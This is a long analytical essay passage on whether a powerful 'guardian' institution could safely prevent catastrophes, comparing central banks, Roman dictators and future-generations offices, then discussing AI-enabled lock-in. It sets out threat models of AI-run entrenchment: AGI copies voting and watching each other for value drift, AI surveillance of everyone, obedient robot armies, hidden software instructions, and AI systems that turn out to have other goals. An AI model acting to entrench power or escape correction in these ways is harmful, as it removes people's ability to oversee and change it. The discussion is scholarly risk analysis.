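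Other economists doubted that independence was the cause. A public that hates inflation, as Germans did after the hyperinflation of 1923, may both demand an independent bank and punish politicians who let prices rise. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that the financial industry's opposition to inflation explained both the independence and the low inflation. In 2008 Sven-Olov Daunfeldt and Xavier de Luna studied 29 countries and found that most had brought inflation under control before they made their central banks more independent. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found in 1992 that legal independence predicted little about inflation in developing countries, where inflation was more closely related to how often central bank governors lost their jobs.

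Turkey's experience suggests that central bank independence matters. President Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. In late 2021 the bank cut its main rate from 19 to 14 per cent even though inflation was rising, and by October 2022 inflation had passed 85 per cent. Rising energy prices contributed, but most countries that faced them had far lower inflation. Independence probably helps keep inflation low where politicians would otherwise interfere, though less than the first comparisons suggested.

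Independent central banks make mistakes too. Many of them thought the inflation of 2021 would soon pass and raised interest rates late. Inflation reached 9.1 per cent in the United States and 10.6 per cent in the euro area in 2022. But people noticed the problem within months, because statistical offices publish inflation figures and shoppers see food prices rise. Legislators questioned the central bankers in public, and the banks raised rates sharply.

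Most central banks have a narrow goal, results that the public can see and a mandate that politicians can revoke. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has based general rules for delegation on features like these. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, and ministers can temporarily take control of interest rates in an extreme emergency. New Zealand's parliament required its central bank to consider employment as well as inflation in 2018, and removed that duty in 2023.

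A central bank that is harder to correct may go beyond its task. In August 2011, when Italy needed the European Central Bank to buy its bonds, the bank's president and his chosen successor wrote privately to the Italian prime minister asking for changes to pensions and employment law. These may have been good ideas, but they had little to do with setting interest rates, and Italian voters could not remove the officials who asked for them.

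### Offices for future generations

Offices that represent future generations have a much broader aim than central banks and far less power. In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations headed by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from ministries and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which let him delay legislation when the government was in a hurry. Members of the Knesset complained about the cost and his interference in their work. When his term ended in 2006 they did not replace him, and in 2010 they abolished the post.

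In 2008 Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its first commissioner for future generations. He could investigate complaints, obtain documents and go to court to stop environmental damage. In 2011 the governing party used its two-thirds majority to pass a new constitution, which replaced the country's specialised ombudsmen with a single one. From January 2012, the commissioner was only a deputy to the new ombudsman and had fewer powers.

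Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner by a 2015 law, and the office still exists. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, took office in 2016. The commissioner can review public bodies' work and make recommendations, which those bodies must answer in public but need not follow. Howe opposed a new motorway near Newport that would have cost well over a billion pounds. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, against the planning inspector's advice. The First Minister cited cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much Howe influenced the decision.

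These cases support the argument for more insulation. The Israeli office had some power to obstruct, and the politicians it annoyed abolished it within a decade. The Welsh office may have survived partly because it cannot block anything. But three cases are few, and Hungary's government was weakening many other checks on its power at the time, so its decision may reveal little about how politicians treat future generations in particular. An office could also have more protection than Israel's without being impossible to remove. For example, a law could guarantee its budget for ten years, or require a second vote after an election before anyone could abolish it.

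### The Roman dictatorship

For about three centuries, the Romans succeeded in making dictators give up a very powerful office. When the Senate thought an emergency needed a single commander, it asked one of the two consuls, the republic's highest officials, to name a dictator. The dictator had one task and at most six months to do it. The other officials stayed in their posts but had to obey him. According to tradition, the first took office around 501 BC, and the Romans appointed more than seventy by 202 BC. Many had modest jobs, such as holding an election while the consuls were away.

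The most famous of these dictators was Cincinnatus, who in Livy's account left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. Much of that story may be legend, but the surviving histories record no dictator of this period refusing to step down.

Roman citizens could sometimes check a dictator during his term. In 217 BC the dictator Fabius Maximus kept avoiding battle with Hannibal, and impatient Romans voted to give his deputy, Minucius, equal power. Minucius attacked, fell into a trap and needed Fabius to rescue him. A defender of guardian institutions could fairly cite this case, since the public was wrong. Rome could recover from the mistake because Fabius still had an army.

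Sulla revived the dictatorship late in 82 BC, after a gap of 120 years. He had marched his army on Rome, and his term had no time limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and hundreds of people died, perhaps thousands. He rewrote the constitution and then resigned. Julius Caesar, who also won power in a civil war, became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life early in 44 BC. Senators murdered him that March, and his ally Mark Antony soon had the dictatorship abolished.

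The balance of power behind the rule had mattered more than its wording. Early dictators led citizen soldiers who wanted to go home to their farms, and after leaving office the dictators had to live among senators who had been their equals. By Sulla's time, many soldiers depended on their general for land and money, so they had more reason to obey him than the law. Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses* that the dictatorship did Rome no harm while it followed the legal forms, and that letting generals keep their commands too long destroyed the republic.

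The modern version of the six-month limit is the sunset clause, a rule that ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Congress put one in the law that the secret court had interpreted as allowing bulk collection of telephone records. It renewed the law several times but let it expire in March 2020, and intelligence officials had no army with which to force another renewal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the law's rules on business records then went back to their 1998 wording, except for investigations that had already begun.

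### From a state to the world

All of these bodies operated within a state that had other centres of power. The FBI could threaten individual critics, but it could not stop Congress from investigating it or newspapers from printing its files. The Roman dictatorship became dangerous once the dictator's army was stronger than anyone who might try to remove him. A global guardian institution that could overrule every government would be in Sulla's position from the start, even if its intentions were good. If governments kept enough force to resist it, they could correct it, but any one of them could also use that force to shelter a dangerous laboratory.

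A single world body would also be harder to learn from, because there would be no other global guardian to compare it with. Economists could study central banks because 16 countries had arranged them differently, and Turkey's neighbours could see what happened when a president took over interest rates. The existing record probably makes secret bodies look better than they are, because historians know only about the abuses that somebody uncovered.

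Some of the work could still follow the example of central banks. An international office that checks orders for synthetic DNA would have a narrow task, and auditors could measure how many test orders it missed each month. The states that created it could then judge whether it worked, and change its rules, without waiting for a catastrophe. Protecting humanity from every serious threat is more like the FBI's old task of watching for subversion. In 1940 the Attorney General, Robert Jackson, warned that the law had definite standards for murder and theft but none for what was subversive. "A threat to humanity" is at least as vague, and officials who defined it themselves could apply it to almost anything.

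## How could a guardian and its values become permanent?

A bad institution does less harm if it soon collapses, and most governing institutions collapse or change greatly sooner than their founders hoped. The best figures are for written constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced the constitutions of almost every independent state since 1789 and found 792, of which 192 were still in force in 2006.

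Their later book gives a typical lifespan of nineteen years. This figure is a median, because only half of constitutions last longer, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the Cline Center's summary of the book. If the risk of failure were the same every year, about 3.6 per cent of constitutions would fail each year and 2.6 per cent would survive a century. On the same assumption, only 0.5 per cent would survive a century if nineteen years were the mean. Elkins and colleagues estimated in 2007 that 19 per cent reach the age of fifty, which is closer to the 16 per cent predicted by a median of nineteen years than to the 7 per cent predicted by a mean of nineteen.

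To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, an institution would need a constant yearly failure rate of about 0.07 per cent, about 53 times lower than a constitution's. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), an extract from the book, shows that a constitution's risk of failure peaks at about fifteen years and then falls, so the few old constitutions are safer than a constant rate implies. Even so, Sweden replaced a 165-year-old constitution in 1974.

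Constitutions tend to last longer if people can change them. Lawrence Friedman (2014), in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, explains that people who cannot amend the original agreement have more reason to discard it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he abolished it in 1937. In the 1990s, a later Brazilian president who wanted another term persuaded Congress to amend the constitution then in force, and it survived. Institutions that last much longer change too. The Catholic Church is nearly two thousand years old, but in 1965 it endorsed a right to religious freedom that a pope had condemned in 1864.

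A guardian with fixed values could not adapt in this way, so to survive it would need to remove whatever usually destroys rigid institutions.

### Removing the causes of collapse

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives four reasons why governments have not lasted, one of which is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a world war. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. In the account the paper uses, Japan's rulers had almost eliminated guns while the country was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

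Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may have different ideas. New technology can spread new values, as the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Finally, people inside a state may overthrow it, either by winning over its soldiers or by defeating them.

A world guardian could weaken most of these threats without advanced AI. Like any singleton, it would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or to show its people a better life. It would already control dangerous technologies, and it could label any invention that threatened its position as dangerous and ban it. Its surveillance could also catch people planning a rebellion, as Bostrom warned.

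Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state survives only if its leaders can find successors who still believe in it. But as long as free countries exist, the state must either expose those successors to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma. Caplan later warned on Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for totalitarianism.

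Removing most of the threats would not make a guardian permanent. Suppose that each of the four causes accounts for a quarter of a constitution's yearly risk. Removing three would raise the median lifespan from 19 years to only 76. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years requires removing about 98 per cent of the risk. A guardian with human staff would still have to replace its leaders when they died, and its soldiers and inspectors could turn against it.

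It is unclear how much the death of rulers matters. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. But they also cite Caplan's view that succession did more than anything else to change communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China. Both can be true. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, kept power after Mao Zedong died in 1976 but soon abandoned much of what he had stood for.

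### Storing values and finding loyal staff

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the causes that remain. They assume that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and let it defend itself. The institution could then pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

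The institution would first need an accurate record of its values. Computers can preserve text almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of each binary digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year, and a machine repairs the copies every year. With 21 copies, a text of a million letters would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing an error after a million years. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that a single earthquake could not destroy them all.

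Even a perfect text may not settle new questions. People have copied the Bible for centuries, but they cannot ask its writers about genetic engineering. An institution with AGI could store a mind that understood what its founders wanted and consult it about new cases. This might be an AI system that had discussed hundreds of difficult examples with the founders, or a digital copy of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

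The institution would also need staff who acted on those values. Human officials have their own ambitions and doubts. AI systems might not, if developers could reliably give them exactly the intended goals, but nobody can do this yet. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find this problem easier because, without competitors, it could spend years examining a system before using it. The system's values would also only need to be close to the founders' values.

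A well-designed system's values might still change as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could make each important decision with copies of the original system, which had learned nothing since its creation. It could give them the facts in different orders and take a majority vote. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had learned more, and report any that seemed to have new aims. If an argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from hearing it. In the extreme, it could end philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that such measures could practically eliminate drift from within.

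They accept that this is the least certain part of their case. Majority voting corrects random errors, but identical copies may all make the same error. If a flaw in the original design made every copy misjudge a situation that first arose a century later, they could vote unanimously for the wrong decision. Testing would not reveal the flaw unless somebody had thought of that situation.

### Surviving disasters and opponents

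Finnveden and his co-authors cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about one chance in 10,000 per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, a society as fragile as today's would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. AI systems could do better because they do not need food. If an asteroid or a volcano filled the sky with dust, they could run on nuclear power until it cleared.

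Human opponents would be easy to stop if loyal AI systems greatly outnumbered them. As an extreme case, the same paper considers assigning an AI system to watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers that, on a rough estimate, could match a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost less than 1 per cent of output. The paper gives past falls of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, so a thousandfold fall could take about 12 to 39 years. The institution might also need far less surveillance, since it would only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling space without permission.

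Finnveden and his co-authors claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one. They accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could not later change. They do not claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists, or that it could withstand a more powerful alien civilisation. They are most confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate could avoid most sources of change.

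### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could last a million years without anyone planning that from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

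To keep power permanently, the leaders would have to make each term safer than the last as well as longer. Suppose their first term lasted ten years and each later term was twice as long as the one before. Seven terms would take them past 1,000 years, and seventeen would take them past a million. If they had a 90 per cent chance of completing each term, they would have a 48 per cent chance of completing seven and a 17 per cent chance of completing seventeen. If their chance of failure instead started at 10 per cent and halved each term, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

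Guardians could take the early steps toward permanent power for good reasons. MacAskill notes that some measures that secure a government's power also reduce the risk of catastrophe. After a pandemic, for example, guardians might ask for ten years of close surveillance. People could object most easily during those first ten years, but the powers would also seem most temporary and most necessary then.

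### When nobody can refuse an order

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The courtiers in Myerson's theory can likewise restrain a leader because he cannot rule without them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could remove a check on dictators, who would no longer need a coalition of supporters if they had loyal robot soldiers and automated officials. An elected leader could make such a force answer to him personally, an engineer could hide instructions in its software, or a foreign enemy could hack it. A company with the most advanced factories might build its own army.

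Suppose the director of the Pandemic Office orders 1,000 human inspectors to arrest her critics, and each inspector independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and telling a newspaper. The chance that none of them does is about one in 23,000. If the inspectors are instead 1,000 copies of one AI system, they will probably all refuse or all obey.

Human consciences are less dependable than this example suggests, because people rarely make such decisions independently. FBI agents carried out COINTELPRO for years, and the public learned of it from a burglary. AI systems could be a better check than people if developers trained them to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the head of government. But a guardian institution that nobody could correct would decide for itself which orders were legal. And if its AI systems turned out to have other goals, it would have no human force left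 to stop them.

### What exactly would be permanent?

A guardian could make several different things permanent, and some would leave people much freer than others.

| What becomes permanent | Example | What people could still change |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler | One leader stays in charge for ever, with the help of digital copies | Only what the leader allows |
| A value | The state must always honour one religion | Anything compatible with that religion |
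| A procedure | Every major decision needs a free vote | Any policy, but not the right to vote on it |
| A prohibition | Nobody may build weapons of mass destruction | Everything else |

A permanent ruler might change his values, though MacAskill doubts that this would happen often, because a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him. Values can also outlast the people who held them. If parents or AI developers could choose the preferences of the next generation, they could pass on their own values almost unchanged. A regime might then need little surveillance, because its citizens would agree with it.

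Values could even persist without anyone trying to preserve them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant learns its user's past values and pulls the user back towards them.

In a simplified version of the model, social conditions change at a steady speed and people's values lag behind. The assistants make this gap 1 + α/λ times as wide, where α is the strength of their pull and λ is how quickly they update. If α is four times λ, the gap is five times as wide. Values still change as fast as conditions do, so this is a delay rather than lock-in. If the assistants never updated, the gap would keep growing. The model is theoretical, and it treats the values that suit current conditions as the best ones, which a dissident would dispute.

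A permanent procedure would leave most questions open. Germany's 1949 constitution attempts something like this by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy, although its final article allows for a new constitution that the German people freely adopt. However, the same rule can have very different effects in new circumstances. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider digital minds that may deserve political rights. Giving each of them one vote would let those that copied themselves fastest win every election, while giving them none might leave billions of beings whose interests mattered without a say. Making today's voting rules permanent would settle whether and how digital minds should vote before people understood the question.

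Enforcing even a single prohibition everywhere and forever would take a body strong enough to enforce much else, although a single prohibition seems to take away the least freedom. If the prohibition were on a weapon, the body's officials could also stretch the meaning of "weapon". Countries might avoid needing a central guardian by each building its automated forces to obey a treaty and letting the others check that it had done so. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such a treaty could remain binding even after every country had come to regret it.

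### Is any lock-in desirable?

The best candidate for a permanent rule is a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation the first time anyone used them. A ban no more durable than a typical constitution would have an even chance of lapsing within nineteen years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might also want to protect some basic human rights for a very long time. They add that people may need some lasting rules to stop anyone from making much worse values permanent.

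But almost anyone can argue this way. MacAskill points out that democrats might think it reckless to leave open the chance of a fascist future, and fascists might think the same about a democratic one. People's confidence in their values is therefore a poor guide to whether those values should be permanent.

The American founders disagreed about how far one generation should bind the next. Thomas Jefferson argued that the dead should not govern the living, and proposed that constitutions expire after nineteen years, a number he got from actuarial tables (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2009, *Introduction*). It happens to match how long constitutions have typically lasted. James Madison saw more merit in letting them endure.

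One clause of the constitution that Madison helped to write supports Jefferson. It prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and another clause barred amendments to it before then. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. If the founders had made the protection permanent and been able to enforce it, a great crime would have continued long after most Americans had come to oppose it.

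Like earlier generations, people today probably have moral blind spots, and they cannot know which of their values their descendants will condemn. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without their elders' prejudices, and on people having to defend their views in open debate. A guardian could block that progress by choosing the next generation's values or silencing its critics.

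A defender of lock-in could reply that moral change is not always progress. In 1933 Germans lost rights they had held in 1932, and lasting protections for voting and free speech would have helped them correct the mistake. This is a good argument for protecting people's ability to change their minds, but not for making any particular conclusion permanent. A ban on the worst weapons is the most defensible exception, since nearly everyone shares its aim and no later generation could undo the harm of breaking it. Even then, people would need to be able to revise its definitions, and each generation could renew the ban without giving anyone permanent power to enforce it.

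### Could anyone really keep control for so long?

Nobody could show in advance that an institution would last for a million years. To have even a 50 per cent chance of doing so, it would need an annual risk of failure of no more than about one in 1.4 million. A century without failure would be good evidence only that the risk was below about 3 per cent a year. Neither its founders nor its opponents could ever be sure whether it would last.

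Centralisation might also create new weaknesses. Finnveden and his co-authors say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about controlling opponents, because one attack might do worldwide damage if power were sufficiently centralised. An institution that banned new ideas to avoid drift would also be less able to understand a danger its founders had not foreseen, but if it allowed free enquiry, its values might change. Finnveden and his co-authors think it possible that institutions with very different starting values would reach similar conclusions if they thought about ethics for long enough, in which case the differences could last only among institutions that refused to do so.

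These doubts apply much less to shorter periods. To have an even chance of lasting 200 years, a guardian would need a yearly risk of failure of about 0.35 per cent, roughly a tenth of a typical constitution's. A guardian with no foreign rivals and a loyal automated police force might achieve that without perfect AI systems or digital copies of its founders, and after 200 years nobody alive would remember life without it.

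## Is permanent misrule a worse danger than the one removed?

Philosophers who study existential risk usually count permanent misrule as a catastrophe of the same kind as extinction. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord put the total risk over the next century at roughly one in six. That total includes the risk of dystopia, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020).

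If both dangers belong in the same total, a guardian has to reduce that total, and making extinction less likely may not be enough. If a guardian cut all the other risks to 5 per cent but had a 12 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total would still be about one in six.

Barnett and Scher (2025) make a similar comparison of AI policies in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and want an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control over AI, misuse and war, but medium-risk for a harmful lock-in such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate an American race to control AI worldwide as high-risk for all of these except misuse. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. Barnett and Scher see a halt as the most credible way to avoid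 extinction, but still think it carries a risk of lock-in.

### Caplan's 5 per cent

In a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. In a passage reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he lowers the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one.

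The difference is so large because Caplan thinks free countries nearby make it hard for totalitarian rulers to find loyal successors. He wrote on Econlib that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps with succession. Genetic tests that cheaply predicted personality might help with it. Caplan's estimate would fall to 3 per cent if such tests existed and people kept their reproductive freedom, but rise to 10 per cent if governments regulated the tests extensively, presumably because a government could select for obedience.

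In another Econlib post, he argues that people underrate moderation and inaction, which is partly why he warns against world government as a remedy for catastrophic risks. He says that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while countries that waged "total war" on it often choked off growth and starved.

Caplan admits that his estimate involves guesswork. The main totalitarian states he discusses were few, all arose in the same century, and none ruled the world. The comparison with poverty is weak, because a country that neglects poverty can change its policy later, while people who neglect a lethal pathogen may all die.

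Caplan's 25 per cent figure does not measure how dangerous it would be for free countries to unite by agreement, because the number of countries might instead fall to one through conquest by a totalitarian state. On the other hand, the figure leaves out any tyranny that lasts less than a thousand years, and he published it in 2008, when automated police and soldiers were a more distant prospect.

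If we take Caplan's numbers at face value, a guardian that replaced every government would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of thousand-year totalitarianism. If that is as bad as extinction, even a guardian that prevented every other catastrophe would be worth having only if the risk of those catastrophes without it was more than about 25 per cent over the millennium, or 2.8 per cent a century. Ord's estimate for this century is far higher than that. Caplan's is probably lower, since he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, so the two may disagree more about the risk of catastrophe than about using a guardian to prevent it.

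80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, roughly estimates the risk of permanent misrule over the next century at 0.3 per cent. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible by a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries it and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. It sets the chance of success so low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. A guardian that could already overrule every government would face much less resistance. If its chance of success were 50 per cent, the overall risk would be about 3 per cent.

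### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model illustrates the trade-off between the two dangers. Suppose that without a guardian, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10 per cent each century. A guardian cuts this to 2 per cent but has a 5 per cent chance each century of turning bad, after which nobody can ever correct it. Assume for now that permanent misrule and extinction are equally bad.

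Over ten centuries, the chance of a good outcome without the guardian is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. With the guardian, people must escape both dangers, so the chance is (0.98 × 0.95)^10, or 49 per cent. On these numbers the guardian is the better choice, although an irreversibly bad outcome is still slightly more likely than not. It would be the worse choice if its chance of turning bad were above about 8.2 per cent a century, because 0.98 × 0.918 is about 0.9.

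Now suppose the outside danger lasts only one century, perhaps because people then develop good defences against it. The table gives the chance of a good outcome after ten centuries in both cases.

| | No guardian | Permanent guardian | Guardian that ends after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger lasts ten centuries | 35% | 49% | 36% |
| Danger lasts one century | 90% | 59% | 93% |

When the danger is short, the permanent guardian is by far the worst choice, because it protects people for one century but exposes them to the risk of its own corruption for ten. A guardian that truly ends after a century gives the same protection and can turn bad only during that century. When the danger is long, ending the guardian early leaves people hardly better off than if they had never had one. On these numbers, a permanent guardian is better than none only if the danger lasts more than about six centuries.

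The best guardian would end when the danger did, and until then it would reduce the combined risk from 10 to 6.9 per cent a century. But somebody has to decide that the danger is over, and a guardian that nobody can correct would make that decision itself, with its own survival at stake.

The size of the danger matters, as well as how long it lasts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent. If the danger were 1 per cent a century and a guardian removed the same four-fifths of it, its own chance of turning bad would have to stay below 0.8 per cent a century. Nobody knows how to build an institution that reliable, or how to tell whether one has been built.

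The model sets the chance of permanent tyranny without a guardian at zero, but a conqueror could impose it. If the chance of that were 1 per cent a century, the guardian in the first example could have up to a 9.1 per cent chance of turning bad and still be worthwhile. The model also leaves out the chance that trying to set up a guardian would start a war, and it holds the guardian's risk of turning bad constant, although founders may be more trustworthy than their heirs.

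### If people could recover

In the model, misrule is a much smaller problem if it can end. Suppose people under a bad guardian have an even chance each century of replacing it with a good one. After ten centuries of outside danger, there is a 74 per cent chance that people are alive and well governed, a 7 per cent chance that they are alive under misrule, and an 18 per cent chance that a catastrophe has happened. Even a guardian with a 60 per cent chance of turning bad each century would do slightly better than no guardian.

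But this calculation counts only the final outcome. Under such a guardian, people would have been misruled for about half of those centuries, and misrule can be horrifying even if it is recoverable. 80,000 Hours points out that the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of the population.

History gives some support to people who expect societies to recover from misrule. The Nazi and Soviet regimes both fell within a century, whereas nobody can recover from extinction. But those regimes had foreign rivals and ageing leaders, and depended on human soldiers. A future guardian might have none of these weaknesses.

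### Could misrule be worse than extinction?

80,000 Hours thinks that being stuck under a stable totalitarian regime could be as bad as extinction or worse. In the first example, with ten centuries of danger, the permanent guardian has a 36 per cent chance of ending in misrule and a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. On a scale where a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, people would do better without the guardian if misrule is worth less than about −0.39.

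If misrule were as bad as a good future is good (a value of −1), the guardian would be worth creating only if its chance of turning bad were below about 3.1 per cent a century, instead of 8.2. If most lives under misrule were still worth living (a value of 0.25), the limit would be nearly 15 per cent. So two people who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about whether to create the guardian.

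People who put survival first often appeal to option value, the benefit of being able to decide later. If people survive, their descendants might overthrow a tyrant or discover that their ancestors' values were wrong. Lukas Gloor, in an article excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), thinks this argument gets too much weight. The descendants who would use the option well are thoughtful and willing to change course, and if such people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. Gloor expects most future suffering to occur where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people are not in control.

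He was writing about extinction risk in general, and he accepts that option value still makes preventing extinction quite a lot more important. But his objection is especially strong against a guardian institution, because people who survive under a ruler they can never remove may see exactly what is wrong and have no way to change it.

### Dahl's worst case

In his Santiago lecture, Dahl argued against guardians by comparing worst cases. A cautious way to choose is to pick the option whose worst result is least bad, a rule known as minimax. Dahl thought the twentieth century showed that the worst of authoritarian rule was far worse than the worst of democracy. He believed people aiming for the best possible result should choose democracy too, because an ideal democracy would give everybody the freedom to help make the laws they lived under, while under ideal guardians only the guardians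 would have it.

He admitted that the public would make mistakes, but replied that every kind of regime makes them and that undemocratic leaders had made the century's worst. He added that being able to make mistakes also gives people a chance to learn.

This last argument does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn. A defender of guardians can also use minimax to argue against Dahl. If a democracy fails to stop a lethal enough pathogen, everybody dies, and most people would consider that worse than living under an authoritarian government. Minimax then favours the guardian only if the guardian can rule out extinction, which no guardian can. If extinction is possible under both systems, and nothing is worse, they have the same worst case and minimax gives no reason to prefer either.

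A democratic world could also end in permanent tyranny, through a conquest or a coup, so saying that permanent tyranny is worse than extinction doesn't help much in choosing between democracy and a guardian institution. People have to consider how likely each outcome is under each system, which minimax ignores because it compares only the worst outcomes.

Dahl's evidence is more useful than his decision rule. The regimes he had in mind claimed to be the true guardians of the common good, and many did terrible things within a few years of taking power. If they are a fair guide to how guardians behave, the model's 5 per cent a century is much too low. But they may not be, because most took power by force and tried to control all of public life. A body set up carefully to prevent pandemics might do better, but no such body exists, so there is no direct evidence that it would.

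### Ending the danger without deciding the future

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, tried to separate protection from control in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He thought a small group might have to take a decisive step to stop anyone from destroying the world with artificial general intelligence. He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration but did not think one was likely.

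Soares argued that the group should end the immediate danger and make no other lasting decisions about the future. It should not lock in its own values, or those of any company, government or nation, or even those of humanity today. If the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago, nobody could have corrected them since. The group should therefore hand the larger questions to some process that allows moral growth.

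This corresponds to the model's guardian that ends after a century, which has a 93 per cent chance of a good outcome. Soares gave several reasons to expect the group to give up its power. People who could solve such a hard problem would have shown unusual competence and good sense. Most people would also, on reflection, prefer to leave room for moral progress, and the serious researchers he knew were already looking for ways to do so. He acknowledged that the situation was "an enormous moral hazard".

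These are all reasons to trust the people who would hold the power, but they don't provide a way for anyone else to take it back. People's good intentions before they take power are weak evidence of how they will use it. Even a leader who resigns may have lasting effects. Sulla gave up the Roman dictatorship, but only after he had killed his enemies and rewritten the constitution.

A single step might also fail to end the danger. In the discussion below the essay, a supporter of it predicted that as computing gets cheaper, individuals will eventually be able to build a world-destroying AI on an ordinary personal computer. Somebody would then have to keep preventing this long after the original emergency, so the group would have to stay in place or pass its powers to a successor. Either would look much more like a permanent guardian than Soares suggests.

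A critic in the same discussion thought it was too early to give up on agreements between states. Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in August 1968, and states signed one in 1972. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons took about two years. Soares's supporter feared that there might be only one to five years to act, so even that pace could be too slow. States can also break treaties, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the biological weapons treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Still, the two treaties weaken the claim that a small group would have to act alone.

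Another reader agreed with Soares but pointed out that if the future is left free, people might use their freedom to torture others. Ruling that out forever requires locking in at least one value.

### The long reflection

Ord's plan for humanity goes further than Soares's and has three stages. People first reach "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. They then hold the Long Reflection to work out what is really valuable. They take bold, irreversible steps, such as redesigning human biology, only after that.

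Ord suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more. In interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and at one point mentions a million years. His reason is that even very thoughtful people have made terrible moral mistakes, such as Aristotle, who cared deeply about ethics but defended slavery. MacAskill would let AI systems suggest arguments but leave the judgements to humans, at least at first.

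The delay would sacrifice little of humanity's future if that future is as large as these philosophers think. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach each year, but according to *The precipice*, the yearly loss is about one part in five billion. Waiting 10,000 years would therefore give up about 0.0002 per cent of what people might one day reach.

Robin Hanson thinks the plan is much harder to carry out than its supporters realise. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices that influence each other can add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, for example, but it would now be very hard to rebuild them all. Hanson says that preventing such changes for centuries would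 take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and that this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

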